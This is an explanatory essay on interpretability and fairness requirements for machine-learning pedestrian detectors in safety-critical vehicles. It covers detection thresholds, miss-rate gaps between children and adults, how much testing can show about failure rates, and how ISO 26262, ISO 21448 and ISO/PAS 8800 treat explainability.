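# Interpretability and Fairness Requirements for Safety-Critical Machine-Learning Perception, and Their Trade-offs Against Performance

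## Learned perception and the three qualities asked of it

Many machines that move among people use machine learning to detect them. A car with automatic emergency braking, for example, has a perception component that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead". Other software acts on those statements by braking or steering. Engineers call such a machine a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses the physical world and acts on it, so a software error can injure someone.

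Developers and researchers want a perception component to be accurate, interpretable and fair. Interpretable means that a person can understand how the model reaches its outputs, and fair here means that the model detects all groups of people about equally well. Interpretability and fairness have a reputation for reducing accuracy, but the evidence is mixed.

### From a camera image to the brakes

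A car is driving along a country road when a child steps out from the verge. A camera in the car takes, say, ten images a second. Each image goes to a detector, a trained model that returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance that a person is there. Many of the boxes are worthless, so the software keeps only those that score above a fixed threshold.

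A single image is weak evidence for an emergency stop, so tracking software links the boxes across successive images. In the usual method, as *ByteTraX* (2026) describes it, the software predicts where a known object should be in the next image, looks for new boxes that overlap the predicted position, and pairs the best match with the object's track. When a parked car half hides the child, the box's score drops, and if it falls below the threshold, the box never reaches the tracker. The method in *ByteTrack* (2021) keeps the low-scoring boxes for a second round of matching, against tracks that the high-scoring boxes left unmatched, so a low-scoring box still counts if it lies where a person was a moment ago.

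Finally, the braking software calculates the time to collision from the two paths and brakes if it is short. The order can differ, as in the simulated system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), where radar comes first. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, the software sends the newest camera image to the detector. Before braking, it rejects images unlike the training data and physically implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, and it travels another two metres for every image lost.

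### Where a detector's behaviour comes from

Older pedestrian detectors relied on visual features that engineers defined by hand. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that deep learning has replaced them. A modern detector is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The small network in Borg and colleagues' system has about 7.5 million parameters.

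Training sets the parameters. Annotators first draw a box around every pedestrian in thousands of images. A training program then feeds the images through the network, measures the error between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times. Developers set aside a second set of images for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a third for a final test.

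Programmers choose the network's structure, the error formula and the tracking rules, but the detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from the images and the boxes. If the training images contain few children, or the annotators overlooked people in the dark, the detector will probably handle those cases badly, and there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to correct. The usual remedy is to retrain with more or better data, which can also change the results on images that caused no trouble before.

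### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the annotators'. Li and colleagues use the common rule that a person counts as detected if the detector's box and the annotated box overlap by more than 50%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A person without such a box is a miss, or false negative, and a box that matches no annotated person is a false positive. The rule can misjudge borderline cases. Borg and colleagues show boxes that fail it even though they contain a person and braking would have been right.

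The counts below are invented. They describe one detector on 2,000 test images that contain 1,000 people, 900 of them adults and 100 children.

| Confidence threshold | Adults missed (of 900) | Children missed (of 100) | False positives | Miss rate, everyone | Precision | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 15 | 400 | 6.0% | 70.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 25 | 100 | 11.5% | 89.8% | 0.05 |
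| 0.7 | 180 | 40 | 20 | 22.0% | 97.5% | 0.01 |

In the row for 0.5, the detector misses 115 of the 1,000 people present, so its miss rate is 11.5%. Its recall, the share of people it detects, is 88.5%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 885 / 985. It produces 100 false positives across 2,000 images, an average of one false box in every twenty images.

Borg and colleagues count false positives per image instead of using a false positive rate. That rate requires a count of true negatives, which here would be the places where the detector correctly finds no person, and an image has no definite number of such places. Precision has a different weakness for road use, because it depends on how busy the street is. On an emptier road, the same detector might produce just as many false boxes but fewer correct ones, so its precision would fall.

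All three rows come from the same network, with only the threshold changed. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 55 more people but adds 300 false boxes, while raising it to 0.7 removes 80 false boxes but misses 105 more people. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) describes the same trade-off, noting that accepting low-confidence boxes brings in more true detections and more false ones. A miss rate quoted without its false positives therefore means little, since a developer can lower it by accepting weaker boxes. Researchers often plot miss rate against false positives over all thresholds, and may summarize the curve as a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rates at nine levels between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image.

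Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each error. Missing a pedestrian can kill, and so can false braking, which engineers call ghost braking. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed but has no chance to counteract a sudden stop. They first limited false positives to one per thousand images, which gave a threshold of 0.448. Some evidence from cars in use suggests that unexpected braking is less hazardous than this analysis implies. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed it in July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But that finding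 covers only one maker's cars, and an unexpected slowdown need not be a full emergency stop.

Tracking does not make single misses harmless, because misses tend to repeat. A detector with a miss rate of 11.5% would miss the same person five times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries if misses fell at random, but whatever obscured the child in one image, such as a parked car or a dark coat, is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

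### Interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a machine-learning system in terms people can understand. This definition is loose, and the field has not agreed on a tighter one. Marcinkevičs and Vogt, in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), suggest that a universal definition may be impossible because so much depends on the application and on who receives the explanation. For a braking system, the recipient could be a driver, a crash investigator or an engineer looking for a fault. Borg and colleagues have in mind the assessor who must judge whether the system is safe.

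Marcinkevičs and Vogt distinguish inherently interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. An inherently interpretable model is one whose form a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules, or a detector that first scores named concepts like "head" and "legs" and then combines the scores. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method that accounts for an opaque model's output without changing the model, for example by producing a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a detection. Some writers reserve "explainability" for post-hoc methods, but many use it interchangeably with "interpretability", which here covers both approaches.

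Post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect what the model computed. For example, a heat map may highlight the child even though the score depended on the zebra crossing.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the detector missed a particular child, which is what a crash investigator needs. A global explanation describes patterns across the whole model, such as scores that fall whenever a person's legs are out of view. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global understanding matters more for finding bias, and local understanding for justifying a particular decision.

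Interpretability has no equivalent of the miss rate. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three ways to test it. Experimenters can test whether explanations help experts do the real task better, for example by finding more faults. They can give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. Or they can measure a formal proxy without human subjects, such as how few features the model uses. Testing the real task gives the strongest evidence but takes the most effort. Measuring a proxy takes little effort, but the proxy is only as reliable as the earlier human studies that linked it to understanding.

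### Group fairness

Group fairness means that a model performs similarly for different groups of people. For a pedestrian detector the natural measure is the miss-rate gap:

miss-rate gap = miss rate for children − miss rate for adults

At the 0.5 threshold in the table, the gap is 25/100 − 90/900 = 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. The overall miss rate of 11.5% barely reflects this gap, because nine in ten of the people in the test are adults. To see it, testers have to label people by group and score each group separately. Li and colleagues did this for eight detectors and found an average gap between children and adults of about 20 percentage points.

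The gap also depends on the threshold. In the table, it is 10 points at 0.3 and 20 points at 0.7, so the lower threshold is fairer by this measure. The ratio of the miss rates favors the higher threshold, because children are missed three times as often as adults at 0.3 but only twice as often at 0.7. Li and colleagues use the difference, which at least tracks the number of extra children missed, but both calculations are valid, so a fairness requirement has to specify the measure as well as the threshold.

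Small groups also make measured rates less precise. With only 100 children in the test, the measured 25% could differ from the true rate by eight or nine points by chance, while the adult figure could be off by about two. A gap of a few points in a test this size may therefore be due to chance.

False positives are harder to divide by group because a box around a traffic cone, for example, contains no person whose age could be recorded. Li and colleagues also had a practical reason for leaving false positives out of their fairness measure. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so a box that matched none of their labels might still contain a real pedestrian.

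### From data to the vehicle function

Engineers write these expectations down as requirements. A functional requirement states what the system does. Borg and colleagues' main one is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A quality (or non-functional) requirement states how well or in what manner the system does it. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 lists eight qualities of a software product, including reliability and security, and Borg and colleagues add interpretability and fairness. Accuracy is easy to convert into a target, such as a maximum miss rate within 50 metres. Fairness is too, once someone has chosen the groups and the measure. Interpretability is harder to convert because there is no agreed way to measure it.

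Any such target holds only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, light and weather in which the system is meant to work. Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow ODD, with clear daylight, a rural road and at most one pedestrian. A low miss rate under those conditions is not evidence that the system would detect pedestrians reliably on a city street on a wet night.

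The safety case brings the requirements and test results together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top-level claim might be that the car brakes safely for pedestrians within its ODD. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the detector's miss rate stays under its limit. That claim needs evidence that the test images cover the people and conditions of the ODD. If the test set contains hardly any children, the support for both claims is weaker than it looks.

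Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, draw this dependence as a chain, which they showed to 19 practitioners at five companies. The chain runs from data quality through annotation precision, model accuracy, perception correctness and the safety case to the quality of the vehicle function. For the child at the verge, this means that the collected images must include enough children, the annotators must draw accurate boxes around them, the trained detector must find them, and the perception component must locate them correctly from one image to the next. Only then can the safety case support the claim that the car will stop.

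The links are harder to quantify than their order is to accept. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that a functional requirement gives a rough idea of the accuracy needed, but not of how precise the annotation must be, since that depends on how the software works. Developers have to translate the functional requirement into an annotation requirement, and some information is lost in the process.

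Different organisations often own different links in the supply chain, which makes faults harder to trace. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) draws on 19 interviews at six companies and four research institutes to examine how annotation errors arise and spread along the automotive supply chain. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), also based on 19 interviews, examines an earlier step, the written instructions for annotators, and finds that flaws in them carry through to the finished perception system. Such interviews are good evidence that errors travel down the chain, since the interviewees have to deal with them, but they don't measure how many more pedestrians a car will miss if one annotated box in fifty is wrong.

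## Arguments for and against requiring interpretability in physical systems

A developer who writes a safety case for a pedestrian detector has to give an assessor a reason to trust a network whose parameters no engineer chose by hand. The reason might be that people understand how the network reaches its outputs, or that it has worked in enough tests. Advocates of interpretability think feasible testing falls far short of showing that the risk of killing someone is low enough. Critics reply that reliability is what matters, whether or not anyone understands the system, and that explanations can make a bad system look good. Calculating how much testing is needed to show that a system is safe enough settles part of this dispute.

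### Why a physical system might need it more

Nobody can write down everything a pedestrian detector should do. A programmer can test a stopping-distance function against a formula, but "pedestrian" is defined only by examples, which always leave out some cases, such as a man carrying a door. Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case for interpretability on gaps of this kind, which they distinguish from ordinary uncertainty. If a radar measures distance to within half a metre, engineers can quantify the error and design around it, but they cannot quantify what a specification omits. A person who can follow the model's reasoning can at least check it against expectations that nobody wrote down.

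Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that the possible outcomes are too many to list. A loan model can approve or refuse, and it is usually clear which answer would be wrong. A car in traffic can do so many things that engineers cannot enumerate them, let alone put a cost on each. They define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected cost of harm when its probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is what remains when the probabilities themselves are unknown. Training deals only with risk, because it minimizes an average over m examples:

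average error = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is the model's output for image i, yᵢ is the annotators' answer, and L is the penalty for the difference. If one image in 10,000 shows someone lying in the road, a detector can miss every such person and barely change its average penalty. If no image shows such a person, the average doesn't measure how the detector handles that case at all.

This argument depends on the task being poorly specified, which is not true of every physical system. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves exempt aircraft collision avoidance because, they argue, a system needs no explanation once engineers have studied the problem well and validated the solution in real use. The argument therefore applies to pedestrian detection only while the task remains poorly specified or the solution has not been validated enough.

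Reviewers also have no code to read. In conventional safety-critical software, an assessor can trace each safety requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise them. Markus Borg, later the lead author of the safety case for the simulated braking system, considers how to do this for a neural network in an essay in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). The trace could point to the code that calls the machine-learning library, to the network's structure, to its parameters or to particular training images, and Borg suspects that assessors may need several of these. He suggests replacing "Safety first!" with "Explainability first!", since an assessor who cannot see why a system is safe has no grounds for certifying it.

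Physical harm can happen too quickly for a pedestrian to ask for an explanation or appeal, as a bank customer can after being refused a loan. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the usual safeguard for a doubtful case, letting the model decline and pass the decision to a person, works only when there is time. Within milliseconds, the only option is something like a dead man's switch, which stops the machine without consulting anyone. Explanations are also useless in the moment, because a driver four seconds from a collision cannot study a heat map. Speed is therefore a reason to understand the detector before the car goes on sale, but not to require the car to display explanations while it is moving.

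Engineers struggle to design a trigger for an automatic stop that covers failures they have not foreseen. A trigger based on low confidence can miss such failures because a model may be highly confident about inputs unlike its training data, as *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) shows. A classifier with a reject option gives each input a score φ and declines to answer when φ lies between −t and t, close to the boundary between two answers. Where there are no training data, the position of that boundary is more or less arbitrary, yet any input far from it still gets a confident score. In the paper's example, a model uses readings from two distance sensors to predict whether a small robot is turning sharply right. It was almost 100% accurate on its training samples but 66% accurate on test samples that the training data did not represent, and it remained highly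 confident outside the training data. The paper proposes a decision tree that divides the input space into boxes and scores each by how much training data it contains, so that engineers can see where training data are lacking. This suits a robot with two sensor readings, but a camera image has millions of pixel values, and a box defined by ranges of those values would mean little to anyone.

The last premise concerns the aftermath of a crash, when lawyers, insurers and engineers all want to know the cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) also states that explanations become more important after a failure, but obtains them without examining the network's internals. The method starts from a failed run, here a collision involving a simulated car with a neural controller, and searches for a set of elements whose removal avoids the failure.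 If the car hits the child when a parked van is present and stops when the van is gone, the van is part of the explanation. This weakens the premise as an argument for interpretable models, since the investigator mainly needs a way to rerun the event with changes. Outside a simulator, that depends on how much the car recorded.

### How much testing can show

All these premises would matter less if a developer could simply demonstrate that the car almost never fails. Suppose that a fleet drives n hours without a failure, and that failures strike independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with that clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

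e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Three million clean hours therefore support a claim of less than one failure per million hours, and nothing stronger.

The required time between failures depends on the size of the fleet. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) cites a calculation by Koopman and colleagues for a million cars that each drive one hour a day. If society accepts one catastrophic failure across the fleet every 1,000 days, the cars must average a billion driving hours between such failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) sets a lower target of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures, and estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once every 50,000 hours.

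| Target: less than one failure per | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 10,000 cars driving without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 150,000 | 15 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | about 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | about 34 years |

Testing works well for the top row. A large fleet could show within a day that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Only a car much safer than a human driver is likely to pass, because one exactly as safe would be expected to have three injury accidents in those 150,000 hours. Testing is impractical for the bottom row, where a single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the time required from 34 years to 54.

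The validation hours must also resemble future driving, and the software must stay the same. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* notes that any update would require validation to start again. This is awkward for learned components, since retraining is the usual way to correct them.

Some estimates of the testing time are shorter. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same kind of statistics and estimates that showing a failure rate half that of its human baseline would take roughly one year of uninterrupted testing, or two or three months for vehicles in mines and other restricted settings. But these estimates cover only the final check of a stable system, after a separate period of testing and repair. Their target is also far weaker than one failure in a billion hours.

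Speed and realism limit how much simulation can help. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that widely used simulators can run in a tenth of real time, and quotes a practitioner who found a fivefold speed-up still too slow. Developers can run thousands of simulators in parallel, but realism is a harder problem, because a simulated hour counts as evidence only if the detector responds to simulated pedestrians as it would to real ones.

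Testing the detector alone on annotated images would also be too expensive. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that such a test would need about 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.16 trillion at €0.775 each. This estimate uses the paper's most favourable assumptions: human drivers have one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, the car must be ten times safer, perception accounts for half of the failures, and one image every ten metres is enough. Several of these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the test to look affordable.

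None of this proves that interpretability would do better. Inspecting a model does not measure its failure rate, so even an engineer who understood a detector thoroughly could not certify by inspection that it fails at most once in a billion hours. Understanding the model might, however, expose a fault before it causes an accident, or help testers choose which test drives are worth doing.

### Reliability without understanding

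Medicine offers good precedents for not requiring interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium steadies mood. By contrast, surgeons harmed patients with radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, which clinical trials later showed to be false. If an opaque tool detects disease better than a transparent one in a proper trial, choosing the transparent tool leads to avoidable deaths.

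Durán (2025) gives a philosophical version of this view, called computational reliabilism. On this account, an output is justified if the algorithm that produced it is reliable. People can establish reliability without seeing inside the algorithm, through indicators of how they specified, coded, used and maintained it. Failure-free hours are only one kind of evidence, so the 34-year calculation does not refute the account. A developer can also point to careful data collection, for example, or to a good record with earlier versions.

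But the medical precedent applies only partly to cars. If a diagnostic tool errs in 5% of cases, a trial with 1,000 patients can measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. No feasible trial could measure a rate of one fatal failure per billion hours. Medicine also usually keeps a doctor between the model and the patient, whereas a car that brakes by itself acts autonomously. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes compelling where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects to opacity in medicine insofar as it undermines joint decisions by clinician and machine or confidence that a model will work on new patients. Automatic braking involves no joint decision, so only the concern about new conditions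 applies, such as streets unlike those in the training images.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan criticizes the demand for interpretability itself. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes her argument that a causal account of a network's output does not justify that output, just as people do not give reasons by describing how their neurons fired. Engineers might trace every step by which an image of a child led to a score of 0.2 and still not know whether 0.2 was reasonable. Krishnan adds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, and would do better to pursue those goals directly.

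Fairness in pedestrian detection is a good example for Krishnan's side. Li and colleagues found the gap in detection between children and adults by counting misses, without looking inside any detector. But counting only works for groups that somebody thought to label. Doshi-Velez and Kim warn about biases that nobody considered in advance, and a detector that often misses wheelchair users will look fine until a tester labels them. Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

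Explanations can also do harm, because an assessor who sees a heat map highlighting the child may stop looking for the fault. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explanations of this kind but concedes that many popular methods give unstable results. It also cites a proof that widely used attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. This is a serious problem because assessors want explanations to help them predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

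The reliability view also faces a moral objection. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people already treat machine learning as trustworthy because it tends to work, and separates epistemic from moral justification. On the road, a detector's good average record is a reason to believe its reports, but the moral question remains because the people it misses did not choose to rely on it.

### Redundancy and monitoring instead

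Critics of interpretability can propose that engineers spend their money on redundant sensing systems instead. Suppose that a camera system and a separate system of radar and lidar (laser ranging) each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* uses this reasoning to turn its goal of 10 million hours between failures into a requirement of 10,000 hours for each system. By the 3/n rule, each system then needs 30,000 hours of driving without a failure, which a fleet of 10,000 cars completes in three hours.

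The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Heavy rain can degrade both, and a parked van can hide a child from both. If just one in 100 of the camera system's failures coincides with a failure of the other, the pair fails once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests. To meet the 10-million-hour goal, the overlap must stay below one in 1,000. Showing that takes about 3,000 camera failures with no coinciding failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the pair directly. Redundancy still makes the car safer, but it does much less to reduce the testing needed to prove it. Developers can save time by provoking failures on a test track, provided those failures overlap as natural ones do.

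A runtime monitor is the other alternative, and the two sides disagree less about it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi and Trapp, 2025) pairs an opaque perception model with an interpretable monitor. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "heavy rain" can be true to a degree. It relates operating conditions to the reliability of the perception component, so engineers can see when to distrust the detector, and it intervenes while the car is driving. On the dataset tested, it improved safety more than other leading monitors did while keeping the system available. Such a monitor does not explain, however, why the detector missed a particular person in good light.

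### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) accepts much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion from Krishnan's. If an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs, and its user does not know which. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build models that people can understand without a separate explanation, and she disputes the assumption that these must be less accurate.

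Varshney and Alemzadeh had already made this argument in terms of safety. Engineers call a design inherently safe when it removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by leaving hydrogen out of an airship instead of adding equipment to stop it igniting. Engineers can do the same with a readable model by finding a bad rule and deleting it. An explanation added afterwards does not allow this, because it is not the rule the model actually applies.

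Their best example is a model they built at IBM to predict which employees would resign within six months. They required its rules to be readable, and the rules showed that the model relied partly on contracts that obliged staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. The pattern was real in the data but was going to disappear. Held-out data from the same period would also have contained it, so using it would probably have raised the model's score on an accuracy test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a broad consensus that such shortcuts can make AI systems unsafe to deploy despite very high accuracy on held-out data.

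Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the argument into a calculation. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already regard as safe, and look for the largest disagreement over a set C of all conceivable inputs, however unlikely:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between two outputs. A decision tree gives a constant output within each leaf, or final branch, so comparing two trees only requires comparing the leaves that overlap. If one tree has 50 leaves and the other 20, at most 1,000 comparisons find the largest difference over every input in the set, including untested ones. Road testing cannot establish this maximum because it covers only some inputs. A large difference calls for investigation but does not prove danger, because the new model may be better at that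 point.

The calculation is poorly suited to pedestrian detection. Wei and colleagues leave tailored methods for neural networks to future research. There is no obvious reference detector that everyone regards as safe, and describing the set of all conceivable street scenes is about as hard as specifying a pedestrian. Detectors built on named concepts help only partly, since an opaque network still has to compute the concept scores from pixels. In 2016, Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that used interpretable models in this way.

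Interpretability is more promising in physical systems with simpler inputs. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a remotely operated machine that buries power cables in the seabed. They collected seven expert hunches about what causes dangerous loads on the machine's cable guide, turned them into model inputs, and checked whether each fitted coefficient had the expected sign and stayed stable from cable to cable. The interpretable model predicts load peaks up to three minutes ahead, and adding the expert knowledge halved its false alarms. But its inputs are quantities such as speed, pressure and depth, which engineers understand before training starts, whereas a pixel has no comparable meaning.

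### Who needs which explanation

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that people want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, which is a difficulty for both camps. Lipton also questions the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs is simple in form but too large for a person to grasp as a whole. Fleisher proposes treating understanding as the basic concept behind all the competing terms, which raises the question of who is supposed to understand what.

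The seminar report edited by Greenyer and colleagues defines explanations relative to an audience. Something explains a given matter to a group only if a representative member of that group understands the matter after processing it. The report gives the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. An engineer can find the reason, an accident on the bypassed stretch, in the log of traffic messages. Most drivers wouldn't understand the log and need a symbol on the map that carries the same information.

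For a car that detects pedestrians, the needs differ roughly as follows.

| Who | Typical question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What do the missed pedestrians have in common? | Patterns across the whole model, plus accounts of odd cases |
| Assessor or regulator | Is the evidence sufficient for this operational design domain? | The model's general behaviour, and how the developer built and tested it |
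| Crash investigator | Why did the car not brake for this child? | A causal account of one event, with a way to reproduce it |
| Driver | Why is the car braking? | One plain reason, in words or a symbol |

The rows for developers, investigators and drivers largely follow Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York. Ward notes that needs also differ between projects. One project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict the model's behaviour beforehand. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls explainability a central requirement because so many parties deal with these machines. For regulators, this includes explanations of the engineering process, such as whether the developer tested enough. A developer can provide such explanations even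 if the detector is entirely opaque.

The requirement "the detector shall be interpretable" is too vague to test. A testable version would require that an engineer, given the explanation tool and fifty pedestrians the detector missed, identify a planted fault within a day.

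## What standards and law require

Precise requirements are rare in the texts that govern cars. Many of these are standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. A company that claims to conform to a standard only has to meet the sentences with "shall", and annexes labelled "informative" are advice. Laws are binding, but the European and British laws on AI and self-driving set broad duties without figures. An American rule on emergency braking does set figures, but only for the behaviour of the whole car.

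### Faults, and failures without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards that arise when something malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a coding error. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the situation occurs (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avert the harm (C1 to C3). A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. The table, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce, amounts to a sum:

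S + E + C = 7 → A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

A total of 6 or less means "quality management" (QM), and ordinary quality control is enough. If engineers rate a sudden, unnecessary stop at S3, E4 and C3, the total is 10, and the function that could cause it needs level D.

A detector can miss a child even when nothing malfunctions and its network runs exactly as trained. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such cases. It covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from functions that perform too poorly for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. One common criterion is that the function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

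The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, a hands-off steering feature for motorways mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers to take over. They rate this S2, E2 and C2, which totals 6, so the feature is QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448 it needs a further risk assessment, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it. They warn that companies often take QM to mean "irrelevant to safety" and do no further analysis. The same could happen with pedestrian braking, because engineers may rate a missed pedestrian as controllable on the grounds that the driver is supposed to brake anyway.

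Neither standard was a good fit for trained models. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, point out that traditional safety standards assume a fixed relationship between code and behaviour, whereas a network's behaviour depends on its training data. ISO 21448 addresses poor performance but provides no framework for an AI system's life cycle, including data quality. Its specific advice on machine learning is in Annex D, which, like all its annexes, is informative rather than normative.

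### A specification for machine learning

ISO tried to fill this gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can produce faster than a full standard. This one adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. A pedestrian detector falls under all three documents. For an AI system without complex sensors, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies them to software that estimates a battery's charge.

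Despite the specification's name, ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page document and gives away only the contents list, foreword and introduction. Readers without a copy have to rely on accounts by companies and institutes that have one for the wording of individual clauses.

According to its introduction, the specification contains few hard limits because AI applications differ so much, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO considered it impossible to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, the reasoning at the core of a safety case. It does not cover hazard analysis.

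A developer must therefore analyze the whole vehicle to work out how many pedestrians a detector may miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this as a weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards do not provide this conversion for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

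The specification is still young and may change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, but has abandoned two preliminary projects for a successor. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed industry professionals and researchers, and found that some individuals knew the document, but formal procedures for conforming to it were largely absent.

### Explainability in ISO/PAS 8800

The specification describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to build their assurance argument. Explainability is one of them, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a clause-by-clause reading by NVIDIA employees of four safety texts. But the specification discusses these properties in detail in Annex D, which is informative. On this evidence, ISO recommends considering explainability but does not require anyone to build a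 detector that people can understand. In another informative annex, ISO's draft of August 2024 also listed saliency maps (a type of heat map) and "interpretable latent features" (internal quantities with a recognisable meaning) among possible training measures.

The clauses on safety analysis, which are binding on a company that claims conformity, may indirectly impose a stronger requirement. Developers must identify the AI system's errors, faults and insufficiencies. The specification models these as a chain in which a triggering condition activates a weakness, which produces an error that spreads through the system. For example, if too few training images contained glare, glare might cause the system to give a child a low score, so that the car does not brake.

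Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that the most popular explanation methods cannot supply such a chain. They derived 19 criteria from the four texts, covering seven stages of development and use, and assessed whether the output of each of six methods could meet them in principle. One criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, a widely used method that ranks inputs by their contribution to an output, fails because a ranking contains no such path. A structural causal model passes because it is a diagram of causes and effects with an equation for each.

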